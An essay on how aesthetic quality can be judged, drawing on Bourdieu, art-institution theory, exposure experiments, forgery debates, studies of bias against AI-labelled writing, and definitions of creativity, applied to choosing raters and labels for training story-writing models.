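This agreement doesn't show that the vision models have found the best videos. The 28 versions came from only five model families, and some differed only in whether step-by-step reasoning was switched on. Wang and colleagues gave them all the same instructions, which were to judge as K-pop critics and consider features such as choreography and editing. They collected no human ratings of quality, and they caution that their study doesn't establish an objective standard. They did compare the models' rankings with early YouTube views for three of the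 groups and found correlations between 0.36 and 0.66, but only the highest remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

The screenwriting project at Alibaba, described at the start, used agreement among commercial models to create extra training labels. Keeping only the pairs on which the models agree would remove many of their random errors but keep every error they share. The company could check for shared errors by giving a sample of those pairs to screenwriters who haven't seen the models' verdicts.

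## Taste as social distinction and the authority of art institutions

Judges who agree about art may have had similar schooling, or have parents with similar jobs. In *Distinction* (1984), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argued that schooling and family background explain much of what people call good taste. He thought taste expresses a person's class position and helps pass it on to the next generation. "Taste classifies, and it classifies the classifier," he wrote. Someone who sneers at a waltz, for example, gives other people a good idea of their schooling, whether or not they are right about the waltz.

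### The Blue Danube and The Well-Tempered Clavier

Bourdieu's survey began in 1963 with 692 people in Paris, Lille and a small provincial town. More interviews in 1967 and 1968 brought the total to 1,217. The questions covered furniture, clothes, cooking and films as well as music and painting, because he expected a person's choices in all these areas to fit together. He included a larger share of middle- and upper-class people than in the population so that he could compare small groups such as teachers and business owners. He left out farmers after a trial showed that the questionnaire didn't suit them. The survey is therefore better suited to comparing groups than to describing France as a whole.

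One survey question asked people to choose their three favourites from a list of sixteen pieces of music. Among working-class people with the lowest qualifications, 65% chose Strauss's *Blue Danube* and 1% chose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. Among upper-class people with the most prestigious qualifications, 11.5% chose the Strauss and 29.5% chose the Bach. Money alone doesn't explain this pattern, since 21.5% of industrial and commercial employers chose the *Blue Danube*, compared with 10% of primary teachers.

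Bourdieu explained such differences with cultural capital, which consists of knowledge, manners and qualifications that bring advantages much as money does. Children can inherit it. A child who grows up with a piano and a shelf of records learns to talk about music without seeming to have studied it, and Bourdieu thought that schools reward this ease more than diligent learning. His other main concept was habitus, a set of dispositions that people acquire from their living conditions and apply, mostly without thinking, to everything from meals to paintings. People who have always had to worry about necessities tend to expect a picture to serve some purpose, while a comfortable life makes it easier to admire a picture's form for its own sake. Bourdieu concluded that Kant, in describing the disinterested pleasure of merely looking, had presented the outlook of a particular social group as everybody's.

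On this theory, a piece of music can lose prestige because too many people like it. Bourdieu compared this to the sale of titles in sixteenth-century England, where so many newcomers bought knighthoods that the older knights pressed for a new title, baronet, to set themselves apart.

The differences in preference that Bourdieu's survey found may partly reflect differences in familiarity with the music. His interviewers also asked who had composed each of the sixteen pieces. Of the people with the lowest qualifications, 67% could name no more than two of the composers, compared with 7% of those with at least a university degree. Someone who has never heard *The Well-Tempered Clavier* can't choose it as a favourite. Bourdieu could fairly answer that unequal familiarity is exactly the sort of inequality he was describing, but it limits what the survey can show about quality, because we don't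 know what the two groups would have preferred if they had known the same music equally well.

France in the 1960s may also have been unusual. But *Research shows social class has a strong influence on cultural tastes* (2018) describes a survey of more than 1,200 Australians in which education and occupation were still key factors in cultural taste.

### Opera lovers who like bluegrass

Peterson and Kern (1996), in *Changing Highbrow Taste*, found that many American opera lovers also liked popular genres, contrary to Bourdieu's theory, which suggests that high-status people will avoid whatever the masses enjoy. They used national surveys from 1982 and 1992, with a total of 11,321 respondents, and classed as highbrows the 354 who liked both classical music and opera and named one of these as a favourite. They then counted how many of five "lowbrow" genres each person liked: country, bluegrass,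 gospel, rock and blues.

| Group | Lowbrow genres liked, 1982 | Lowbrow genres liked, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Highbrows | 1.74 | 2.23 |
| Everyone else | 1.80 | 2.07 |

In a 1992 survey, only three highbrow respondents disliked every lowbrow and middlebrow music genre listed. Peterson and Kern concluded that omnivores, who are open to everything, were replacing snobs.

The trend didn't last. Rossman and Peterson (2015), in *The Instability of Omnivorous Cultural Taste Over Time*, followed ten genres through the same series of surveys, including those of 2002 and 2008. The median American liked three of the ten genres in 1992 and two in every other survey. The researchers think omnivorousness was either a fad or an effect of changes in how the surveys worked. However, people with more education and higher incomes liked more genres throughout the period, which still doesn't fit the picture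 of the educated snob.

Peterson and Kern tried to reconcile their findings with Bourdieu by suggesting that omnivores may set themselves apart by how they listen. A professor might enjoy country music as a tradition with great performers and links to the blues, without identifying with it as a devoted fan does. This is plausible, but the surveys recorded only what people liked, not how they listened. The suggestion also makes the theory harder to test, because if avoiding country music and enjoying it knowledgeably both show a desire for distinction, it is unclear what would show a lack of that desire.

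The more modest claim that education and class help to predict taste still holds, although the tastes that go with high status can change. Such changes should make us cautious about treating educated people's preferences as evidence of quality. Educated Americans' musical tastes had broadened by 1992 but narrowed by 2002, which would be odd if they had broadened because people discovered the merits of more kinds of music.

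### Making something art and making it good

Museums, galleries and critics have an authority that ordinary viewers lack, because they seem able to turn an object into art. Danto offered an explanation in his 1964 essay "The Artworld". He argued that no visible difference makes Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* art and the supermarket's cartons mere packaging. The difference depends on a background of artistic theory and knowledge of art history, which he called the artworld. A box like Warhol's could not have been art in 1800, because no theory of art at the time allowed for it.

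The American philosopher George Dickie developed this idea into a definition that relied more on people and their roles. His 1974 version defined a work of art as an artefact that someone acting on behalf of the artworld has given the status of "candidate for appreciation". That person can be the artist, so no committee decision is required. In 1984 Dickie dropped the language of conferring a status and defined a work of art as an artefact of a kind created to be presented to an artworld public.

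Neither philosopher's account of what makes something art tells us what makes it good. An object can be a candidate for appreciation without deserving any. Dickie meant his definition to cover bad art as well as good, as any definition must if the phrase "bad painting" is to make sense. The British philosopher Richard Wollheim asked whether the artworld's representatives have good reasons for choosing what they put forward. If they do, those reasons, rather than the institution's approval, seem to explain why the object matters. If they don't, it's hard to see why anyone should care about their choice. Dickie could reply that he was only classifying objects, but he would then have to give up any claim that the institution's approval makes a work valuable.

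Peterson and Kern write that it had become increasingly obvious that the quality of art lay in the art world's evaluations and not in the work itself. The history of one collection makes this hard to believe. The painter Gustave Caillebotte died in 1894 and left his Impressionist paintings to the French state. According to Cutting (2003), the influential painter Jean-Léon Gérôme reportedly said that accepting such "filth" would be a blot on morality. After years of haggling, the state took 38 pictures, including Renoir's *Bal du Moulin de la Galette*, and turned down the rest. The Renoir is now among the most famous Impressionist paintings. If the art world's evaluations constituted quality, the painting would have improved as its reputation rose over the following decades, even though the painting itself had not changed. It is more natural to say that Gérôme was wrong. The art world was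 also divided in 1894, since Renoir and Caillebotte belonged to it too, so anyone who relies on its evaluations must first decide whose count.

### An argument against trusting experts

People often take Bourdieu's work to show that expert opinion about art is worthless. The argument, which is more sweeping than his own, goes like this:

1. Experts' verdicts on works of art are caused by the experts' social position.
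2. Causes of that kind don't track quality, because they would have produced the same verdicts whether or not the works were good.
3. So experts' verdicts are no evidence of quality.

The claim that taste has social causes is partly true. But Bourdieu's figures show only tendencies. Even in the group that chose *The Well-Tempered Clavier* most often, about 70% left it out of their three favourites. He also asked people what they liked, not what they thought was best.

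The claim that such causes don't track quality is much more doubtful, because social position affects who gets training. Suppose that half of lawyers' children study music but only 5% of labourers' children do. Researchers play everyone two recordings and ask which one contains a wrong note. People with training get it right 90% of the time, and people without it 55%. The lawyers' children then average about 73% and the labourers' children about 57%. Class unfairly predicts who hears the wrong note, but the trained listeners' judgments are still more accurate.

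Bourdieu's own account of art appreciation leaves room for this reply. He compared a work of art to a message in code, and thought that someone who hasn't learned the code feels lost in a chaos of sounds or colours. If so, people who have learned it hear things that others miss, whatever their reasons for learning it. But the same lessons could teach a student to follow the voices in a fugue and to be ashamed of enjoying a waltz. Researchers can check the score to confirm the wrong note, but they have no such simple way to check a judgment of the fugue's value. The example therefore proves only that training can make judgments more accurate even when access to it is unequal, and it would take separate evidence to show that a critic's training does this.

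The argument also assumes that quality is independent of how trained people respond. If the responses of experienced listeners determine which music is good, the expense of the education that gives them this experience wouldn't make their responses misleading, but it would be a reason to give more people that education.

Even if both premises were true of every expert, popularity would be no better a guide to quality. The working-class preference for the *Blue Danube* and the votes on a story forum have social causes too. Anyone who dismisses critics because of where their tastes came from has to dismiss the public for the same reason. It is more reasonable to give a verdict less weight as evidence when we can identify a particular cause of it that has nothing to do with quality. Psychologists have studied one such cause experimentally.

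### Seeing a picture again

Mere exposure is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even without remembering the encounters. Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, suspected that it helps keep famous paintings famous. He matched 66 pictures from Caillebotte's collection with 66 others by the same artists, similar in style, date and subject. He and an assistant then searched Cornell's libraries and found 4,232 reproductions of the pictures in 980 books.

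When 166 students saw the pairs, they preferred the picture that appeared in more books 59% of the time, although they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures. Cutting rejected the explanation that publishers reproduce the better pictures and students can tell which those are, writing, "I don't believe this for a moment." He tested 63 children aged six to nine on 24 of the pairs, and they chose the more published picture only 51% of the time. That result fits his theory, because children have seen less art, but they have also had less practice at judging it.

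In his last experiment, spread over 21 lectures in a later year, he showed a class the *less* published picture of each of 51 pairs four times and the more published one only once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. He then asked the 116 students present at a further lecture to choose between them. They chose the more published picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. A few seconds of viewing had removed the preference for the more published pictures, though it didn't clearly reverse it. If students had been responding to quality alone, the extra showings should have made no difference.

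In Cutting's experiment, students slightly preferred pictures in the Musée d'Orsay in Paris to pictures held elsewhere. The museum's pictures also appeared in the books about twice as often, and the preference disappeared once Cutting allowed for how often each picture appeared. Hanging in a great museum may therefore make a picture popular mainly by getting it into books. Quality could still play a part, however, because if better pictures appear more often, correcting for appearances also removes some of the effect of quality.

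All of Cutting's pictures were by major painters, so his results don't show that exposure would make people like a bad picture more. The University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* explains that this led a team of philosophers there and elsewhere to try the experiment with worse art. Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) used Thomas Kinkade's cottages as the bad art and landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as the good. They varied how often people saw each picture, then asked how much they liked it. *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* reports that repeated exposure made people like Kinkade's paintings less, but didn't reduce their liking for Millais's landscapes in the same way.

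People may have come to like Kinkade's paintings less because they got bored, not because they gradually noticed how bad the paintings were. The comparison used only one painter of each kind, and Kinkade's pictures closely resemble one another. Cutting mentions that in laboratories liking can fall after very many repetitions, whatever the quality. The choice of bad art is also a concern. Meskin and colleagues admit that they considered works by another painter, Armen Eloyan, but dropped them because the paintings grew on them. By their own criteria, bad paintings should have become less likeable. A study that excludes any bad art that improves with exposure can't establish that bad art never improves this way.

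Together the experiments suggest that exposure has limits but can determine which works of similar merit people prefer. Which of two Renoirs is more popular may depend largely on which one publishers happened to print. Exposure may help a painting much less if people find nothing new in it when they see it again. If so, lasting fame is better evidence that a work is good than that it is better than similar works that were forgotten. Cutting assumed that works in the canon deserve their place and that many works outside it deserve one equally.

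### Recruiting by degree, country or job

A company that requires raters to have a literature degree will get people who have practised reading closely, but also more people whose parents owned a lot of books. To find out whether training or class background matters more, it could recruit literature graduates and people who never studied literature, from both rich and poor families, and compare their choices. If the graduates choose alike whatever their background, their training probably explains more than their class does. But they might have learned the same snobbery in their seminars, so the company would need other tests, such as whether raters notice faults deliberately added to a text, before it treated the degree as a sign of better judgment.

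Hiring raters from many countries may add less variety of taste than it seems to. Li surveyed 1,048 people in China's most developed megacities about music, interviewed 21, and found that foreign music had become a form of cultural capital there. A well-educated rater from one of these cities might therefore prefer a foreign-sounding song for much the same reason a Parisian once preferred Bach. If a company recruits only English-speaking graduates in ten capital cities, its raters could all come from the same social class.

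Taste varies by profession even among people of similar social standing. In Bourdieu's survey, only 4% of secondary teachers chose the *Blue Danube*, about a fifth of the share among business owners. A panel of editors, teachers and writers would probably have tastes similar to those of the teachers. Recruiting all of them through one professional network, as the designers' panels of 2026 did, could narrow the range of tastes further.

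The exposure experiments raise a problem that careful recruitment can't solve. Cutting changed students' preferences with four brief viewings spread over a term, whereas a full-time rater may read hundreds of stories by the same model. The rater might grow fond of the model's habits or sick of them, and either change would affect the picks even if the stories were no better or worse. The company could check for this by giving some of the same pairs to people who have never read the model's work.

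## Forgery, provenance and whether a work's origin affects its value

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, one of the most respected experts on Dutch art, examined a previously unknown painting of Christ at Emmaus and announced that it was by Vermeer, and perhaps his greatest work. A museum in Rotterdam acquired it for more than half a million guilders. In 1945 the Dutch authorities arrested the painter Han van Meegeren because another supposed Vermeer had passed through his hands to the Nazi leader Hermann Göring. Selling a national treasure to the enemy was a serious crime, so van Meegeren confessed to the lesser crime of forging both pictures, and he proved it by painting another "Vermeer" in front of witnesses.

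The canvas had not changed, but hardly anyone has called the Rotterdam picture a masterpiece since. Either its early admirers misjudged how good it looked, or part of a painting's value depends on its provenance, meaning who or what made it, when and how. Readers face the same question when they enjoy a story and then learn that an AI model wrote it.

### What is wrong with a fake Vermeer

The philosopher Alfred Lessing argued in 1965 that nothing is aesthetically wrong with a forgery. If van Meegeren's picture was beautiful in 1938, it was still beautiful in 1946, and Lessing thought it was snobbery to say otherwise. The picture lacks originality, because Vermeer worked out a new way of painting in the seventeenth century and van Meegeren borrowed it almost three hundred years later. On this view, the forgery keeps its aesthetic value but has much less artistic value than people had supposed.

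Lessing's view doesn't explain why the picture now looks so unlike a Vermeer. Its heavy-lidded faces remind many people of 1930s film stars. Nelson Goodman's explanation in *Languages of Art* (1968) was that Bredius had no group of known van Meegerens to compare with the Vermeers, and that every fake experts accepted made the next one look more typical. Once people knew which pictures belonged in which group, even amateurs could learn to tell them apart.

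Suppose you can't see any difference between a Rembrandt and a copy hanging beside it. Goodman argued that knowing one of them is a copy should still affect how you look at them today, because it is evidence that there may be a difference you could learn to see.

Denis Dutton thought both accounts left out what the artist did. In "Artistic Crimes" (1979) he argued that every work of art, even a painting, is a kind of performance, and that a forgery misrepresents what the performer achieved. If we learn that an engineer sped up a dazzling piano recording, it sounds the same as before, but we were wrong to admire the pianist's speed. Gregory Currie developed a similar idea in *An Ontology of Art* (1989), arguing that appreciating a work means appreciating how the artist arrived at it, including the problems the artist had to solve and the methods available at the time.

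Kendall Walton's "Categories of Art" (1970) links a work's origin to how it appears. Walton imagined a society that has no paintings but makes works called guernicas. Each has the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica*, but its surface bulges out from the wall like a relief map, and every guernica has a different terrain. Picasso's picture would count there as a perfectly flat guernica. We find it violent and disturbing, and we ignore its flatness because all paintings are flat. People used to jagged guernicas would notice the flatness first and might find the work cold or restful.

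Walton thought only some categories are correct for a work, depending partly on what the artist intended and which categories the artist's society recognised. We can't always find these things out by looking at the work. If Walton is right, Lessing can't completely separate a work's beauty from its history, because we need the history to know which category to view the work in.

### A perfect copy and a text

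Van Meegeren's picture was a new composition in an old style. An atom-by-atom copy of a real Vermeer, made by a machine, is a harder case. Lessing would say the copy is exactly as beautiful as the original but shows no originality. Walton would presumably say it looks the same as the original, provided we view both as seventeenth-century Dutch paintings.

Goodman's argument fails for a perfect copy, because no amount of training would reveal a difference that doesn't exist. He could reply that we can never be sure a copy is perfect. That is true of real copies, but then origin matters only as a clue to differences in the object.

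Dutton and Currie both value achievement, but they disagree about an exact copy of a Vermeer. Dutton would say that making the copy is a different performance from painting the original. Currie held that a painting can have many instances, as a novel can, so someone looking at an exact copy can appreciate everything Vermeer achieved. Currie's view seems better here, as long as anyone who displays the copy is honest about where it came from.

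A text has no original object to counterfeit. Goodman pointed out that any correctly spelled copy of a novel is the novel, so a cheap paperback of *Middlemarch* is as genuine as a first edition. But people can still lie about who wrote a text. In the 1760s the Scottish writer James Macpherson published what he said were translations of an ancient Gaelic bard called Ossian, and readers all over Europe admired them. Macpherson had drawn on some real ballads but made up much of the poetry.

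Macpherson's poems are awkward for Lessing's theory because they were quite original for the 1760s. The problem was that Macpherson had misrepresented what he had done, which fits Dutton's theory. The problem is the same when someone publishes a chatbot's story as their own. Walton's theory also applies to such a story. Fluent prose might impress us in a beginner's work, but we take it for granted in a chatbot's, much as we take flatness for granted in a painting.

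In a 1939 story by Jorge Luis Borges, Pierre Menard, a twentieth-century Frenchman, composes passages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. Goodman would say that Menard has only produced another copy of Cervantes's text. Currie would count it as a new work, because Menard reached the same words by a very different path. A reward model that receives only the text would have to give both versions the same score, so it cannot represent any value that depends on the path.

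### Why people pay for originals

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people think like Dutton. In the five experiments of *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Paul Bloom asked people to value originals and duplicates in imaginary scenarios. They varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and how the original and the duplicate were made. In one scenario, two artists painted almost identical pictures. People valued the second picture less if its painter had copied the first than if the resemblance was a coincidence.

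Newman and Bloom tested two explanations for why people value originals over copies. One is that people value a unique creative performance, an idea Newman took from Dutton, according to the British artists' organisation a-n. The other is contagion, the feeling that an object keeps something of a person who touched it. The results supported both, and the British Psychological Society explains that even the closest copy falls short in both respects.

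*The Vanity of Small Differences* argues that even if belief in contagion began in magical thinking, it doesn't clearly lead us astray when we judge art. Prices are a poor way to settle whether it does. Adler (2023) argues that the art market depends on a norm of authenticity that is often arbitrary and ultimately a fiction its members agree on. Performance could explain both why someone would pay a fortune for Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* and why it should matter who wrote the words on a screen, while contagion could explain only the first.

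### The same story with a different label

The largest set of experiments on labelled writing is *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans. They ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants and preregistered them all, recording their plans in advance. In most of the experiments, participants read a poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some that an AI had written it and others that a person had.

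Labeling creative writing as AI-generated had a small effect on ratings, but the effect was hard to remove. The label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, puts the difference at 0.24 standard deviations and reports a significant drop in 14 of the 16 experiments. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time.

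Raj and colleagues' *Online Appendix* describes many attempts to remove the penalty for writing labelled as AI-generated. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment, but not in the next. Having people first read about AI's emotional abilities made no reliable difference, nor did giving the AI a name and a gender. Describing the piece as a person's work with AI help brought about the same penalty as saying that the AI had written it alone. Weak writing wasn't the cause either, because when 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors, an AI label still lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points.

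*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, found no reliable effect. Each of its 254 participants read one of two very short stories by Claude. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with a human label, 4.52 with an AI label and 4.37 with no label. The gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly −0.17 to 0.45). That range includes the 0.24 from the larger project, so the two results don't conflict.

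De Rooij (2025), in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, combined the results of many earlier experiments on pictures. AI labels had a small negative effect on how people perceived features such as colour and on feelings such as liking, and a moderate negative effect on judgments of meaning. The effects varied widely. Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, reports that they were weaker among younger people, weaker in laboratories and galleries than online, and almost absent in some settings. De Rooij warns that many experiments presented the AI as an independent artist, whereas artists mostly use it as a tool.

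The effect also depends on what researchers measure. In a study of 654 people, Abel and Johnson (2025) found that an AI label lowered assessments of a story but not how long people spent reading it, or how much they would pay or work to finish it. This held even for the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The effect may be stronger when people compare works. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) found a preference for human art when people had to choose between two works, but not reliably when they rated works one at a time. Reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs, so labels could affect them more than the average drop in ratings suggests.

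AI judges also respond to authorship labels. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found that both people and AI models favoured literary passages labelled as human-written, people by 13.7 percentage points and models by 34.3. They suggest that the models acquired this bias during training. A company that replaces human raters with a model therefore still has to decide what to tell it about authorship.

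Telling readers that AI wrote a story can lower their rating of it, even if they would otherwise prefer it. In *Bot or not*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg gave 1,498 adults a story by either a person or ChatGPT, then told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had. People rated ChatGPT's writing higher in quality, but they also rated a story higher if they thought a person had written it. The published version used only six stories, three of them by people, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings*, so the study can't show that AI generally writes better fiction.

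### Prejudice, inference or achievement?

Suppose a reader rates a story 5 out of 7 when she thinks a person wrote it, but would have rated it 4 if she had thought an AI wrote it. She may dislike AI and let this affect her judgment of the prose. The effect on colour looks like such a prejudice, since a picture doesn't become less colourful when its label changes. (Walton might reply that the picture can look dull for its category.) PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable* (2023) describes an experiment in which only people who strongly believed that creativity is uniquely human felt less awe at a painting with an AI label. But someone could hold that belief for considered reasons, so the result doesn't prove prejudice.

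The reader may instead use the label as evidence of effort or intention. Participants in the experiment by Todasco and Cesare guessed that the same story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was labeled human and 6 minutes when it was labeled AI. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, whatever its label. In 2004 the psychologist Justin Kruger and colleagues found a similar pattern with a human poet. People who were told that the poet had spent 18 hours on a poem rated it higher than people who were told 4 hours.

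Relying on effort as a sign of quality can be reasonable when quality is hard to see. If a narrator contradicts himself, a reader who trusts the author will look for a reason and may find one. But a reader who has carefully finished a 200-word story has better evidence of its quality than a guess about how long it took to write. The inference can also go wrong, as it did for people who thought an AI had written the prize-winning stories.

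The philosopher Emanuele Arielli asks whether effort is only a sign of quality or is valuable in itself (*Proceedings of the European Society for Aesthetics*, 2024). He points out that people have also admired artists for making difficult things look easy, and that Lucio Fontana became famous for slashing canvases, which takes very little time. Fontana's slashed canvases seem to matter because he thought of the idea first, which is closer to achievement than to hours of work.

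On Dutton's or Currie's view, the reader may therefore be right to lower her rating, because producing those words was a greater achievement for a person than for an AI. If this fully explained the lower ratings, labels should affect judgments of skill and creativity more than judgments of beauty. De Rooij's results fit this fairly well. Raj and colleagues found evidence against it when they asked some people to judge a piece's artistry and others to judge its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered ratings by about the same amount in both groups, although a story is no less coherent because an AI wrote it. But this was a weak test, because both groups then answered the same questions about how appealing the piece was.

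Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.327 points on average, and all but 0.034 of this disappeared once they allowed for how authentic people thought the writing was. However, readers might call a story inauthentic because they already dislike it. The word could also express a prejudice, a guess about the author's intentions or a judgment of achievement, and the finding doesn't show which.

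No experiment of this kind can show which rating was correct. Suppose the reader's story deserves 4 for how it reads, plus 1 for the achievement if a person wrote it. If ChatGPT wrote it, readers who see the AI label are right to give it 4, and the false human label leads other readers to overrate it. If only the text matters, both groups should give the same rating, but the gap between them doesn't show whether that rating is 4 or 5. Calling the gap a "bias" or a "penalty" assumes an answer. Raj was careful about this, telling Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the study doesn't address the quality of AI writing.

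### Blind or informed raters

A company can hide a story's origin from its raters or tell them about it. Blind ratings capture how a story reads, and informed ratings can also reflect achievement. Hume's demand that critics be free of prejudice supports both approaches. Raters can more easily set aside a friendship with the author if they don't know who wrote the story, but they need to know who the intended audience was to judge from its point of view.

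Blind raters still guess at a work's origin. In the experiment by Todasco and Cesare, readers who saw no label guessed that the story had taken 75 minutes to write, about half the guess of readers told that the author was human but 12 times the guess of those told that it was an AI. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) points out that experiments with labels can't show what people assume without one, and reports that people who love AI-generated art tend to think a human made it. A blind rating may therefore include credit for an achievement the rater only imagined.

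Blind rating can also hide information that raters would want. If a model reproduces a brilliant paragraph from a little-known novel, a blind rater may credit the model for the novelist's work. On Lessing's view, copying doesn't make the paragraph less beautiful, so the rating would be correct as a measure of aesthetic value but badly wrong as a measure of the model's originality.

Ratings cause a different problem when raters know which stories are AI-written. If both stories in a pair come from the same model and a rater takes 0.3 points off each for being AI-written, the rater's choice between them stays the same. The choice can change when a company compares AI stories with human ones. Suppose raters choose the human story half the time when they don't know which is which, but 57% of the time when they do. The reward model receives only the text, so it can account for the extra seven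 percentage points only by giving lower scores to features that are more common in AI stories, such as a favourite phrase. Training would then teach the generator to avoid that phrase. Its stories would be harder to recognise as AI-written, although raters had marked them down for their origin and not for the phrase.

The company could tell one group of raters where each story came from and withhold this from another group. Asking the same people to rate each story before and after telling them would be cheaper, and *Beauty Is Human* cites evidence that people lower their rating of an image when they learn afterwards that an AI made it. But raters may not want to contradict their first score, or may guess what the researcher expects. Which ratings to train on depends partly on what readers will know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a bedtime story knows that an AI wrote it, so the informed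 raters' situation is closer to theirs.

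## Novelty, surprise and value in definitions of creativity

An author's achievement often lies partly in doing something new, so researchers who collect ratings of stories often ask about creativity as well as quality. Most definitions of creativity require a work to be good in some way as well as new. Whether anyone has written a thing before is a question of fact, but under these definitions a new work isn't necessarily creative.

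Psychologists mostly use the "standard definition", which requires a creative idea to be both original and effective. "Effective" can mean useful, fitting or valuable, depending on the task. Requiring effectiveness excludes nonsense such as a random string of letters, which is almost certainly original but which hardly anyone would call creative. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, report that researchers widely accept the definition but have found it hard to turn into a score.

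### Sleep, newts and benzene

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. An idea can be new to the person who has it or new to history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare thought of this first, but the girl has still been creative. Boden calls her idea P-creative ("psychological"), and calls an idea H-creative ("historical") if nobody has had it before. Unlike the girl, a language model trained on *Macbeth* could produce the image by copying it from the play.

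Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when cartoonists drew Ken Livingstone, a mayor of London known for loving newts, with a newt's crest and tail. Exploring means finding new possibilities within an existing style, such as the sonnet. Transforming changes the rules of the style, which allows ideas that were impossible before. Boden's example in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) is the chemist August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, which broke with chemists' view of such molecules as strings. Boden admits that there is no sharp line between exploring and transforming. Even a trivial change to the rules allows something new, so someone has to judge whether the change was fundamental.

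A computer can combine ideas endlessly, but making valuable combinations is harder. Boden describes JAPE, a 1990s program that made up riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." In 2009 Boden thought combining was the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because they lacked the huge store of associations people use to recognise a good combination. Language models have since acquired much of that store, but people still disagree about which combinations are good. Boden counted two meanings of "new" and three of "surprising", but thought nobody could say how many "valuable" has, and concluded that many arguments about creativity are really arguments about value.

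### Simonton's formula

The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton turned a similar definition into a formula:

c = (1 − p) · u · (1 − v)

Here c is the creativity of an idea, p is its initial probability (how readily it came to the person who had it), u is how useful it turned out to be, and v is how much the person knew about its usefulness before thinking of it. All four run from 0 to 1, so 1 − p measures originality and 1 − v measures surprise. Suppose a novelist thinks of an ending that was unlikely to occur to her (p = 0.1), that works well (u = 0.8), and whose success she could hardly have foreseen (v = 0.2). Its creativity is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576.

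Simonton (2021), in *Defining Creativity*, uses the example of a bank safe made of soap bubbles to explain why he multiplies the three terms. The safe is highly original but useless. Adding the terms would give it credit for originality, whereas multiplying them gives it zero. Multiplying also makes high scores rare, since an idea that scores 0.5 on all three scales gets only 0.125.

The surprise term is the least obvious. Someone who solves an equation by a method they already know gets a useful answer but learns nothing new, so Simonton gives the solution no credit for creativity. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) suggest comparing how useful an idea seems before and after someone tries it. This fits fiction rather well, because a premise that sounds hopeless in a summary sometimes makes a good novel.

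In *Scientific Creativity* (2021), Simonton stresses that all three numbers describe the idea from its creator's point of view, and that other people's later judgments are separate. But a company training a writing model needs those judgments. Suppose editors think the novelist's ending barely works and set u at 0.3. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, although the ending is as original and surprising as before. To decide between 0.576 and 0.216, we would have to know whether the editors or the novelist had better taste.

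If we average the scores of judges who disagree, the result may match no one's view. For example, if half of the judges set u at 0.8 and half at 0.3, the average creativity is 0.396, which neither group would accept as its own score. Simonton expects averaging to work badly because moviegoers, critics and film historians often disagree, and because what goes viral may not last. He also thinks that agreement is stronger in physics than in psychology, and weaker still in arts such as poetry. As earlier sections explained, a stable average of expert creativity ratings doesn't show that the experts are right.

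### Must a creative idea be any good?

Some philosophers would remove value from the definition altogether. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, point out that a torturer can be creative. They think the inventor of a new kind of rack would be creative even if it killed people too quickly to be any good as an instrument of torture.

Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic, but Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in his system. The system failed at its main purpose, yet nobody would call it uncreative. This is a problem for Simonton, who gives a perpetual motion machine a creativity of zero, however ingenious it is, because it can't work. Simonton could say that Frege's work was somewhat useful, since it inspired Russell and others. Hills and Bird reply that Frege would have been just as creative if he had never published it.

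Hills and Bird also argue that we can recognise creativity without judging value. The designer of the Britannia Bridge in Wales used huge iron tubes to increase the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. They say we can see that this was creative without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or benefited anyone. This example is less convincing, because the tubes impress us partly because they solved the problem of carrying trains across a wide strait, which makes them effective in the standard definition's sense.

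Defenders of the value condition often cite Kant's remark that there can be original nonsense. Hills and Bird answer that the remark shows only that originality isn't enough for creativity. The other condition could be something besides value, and they propose imagination. On their definition, creative people use their imagination to come up with many new ideas and are motivated to carry them through. A random string of letters doesn't qualify because nobody used imagination to produce it.

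This definition describes creative people well, but it is less helpful to raters, who usually see a single story and can't tell from it what its maker is disposed to do. A company that wants new stories worth reading would also still have to judge their value separately, even if "creative" didn't imply value. Hills and Bird themselves argue in *Against creativity* that being more creative often conflicts with producing things of value.

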